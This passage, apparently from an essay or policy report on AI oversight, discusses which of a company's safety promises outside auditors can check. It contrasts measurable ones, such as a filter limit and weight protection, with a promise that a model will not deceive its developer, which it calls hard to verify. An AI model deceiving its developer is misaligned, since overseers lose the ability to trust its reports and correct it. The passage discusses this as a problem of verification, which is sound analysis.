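Outside review is therefore likely to work better for some promises than for others. An evaluator can determine whether Larkfield's filter stayed within its limit of 10, whether the company protected its weights as described, and whether it ran its tests before using a model internally. Seth and Sankarapu themselves accept that behavioural tests are often adequate for narrow, measurable properties such as the filter's limit. A promise that a model will not deceive its developer is much harder to verify, and an auditor who reported only that the company had followed its procedures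 could give the public more confidence than the evidence justified.
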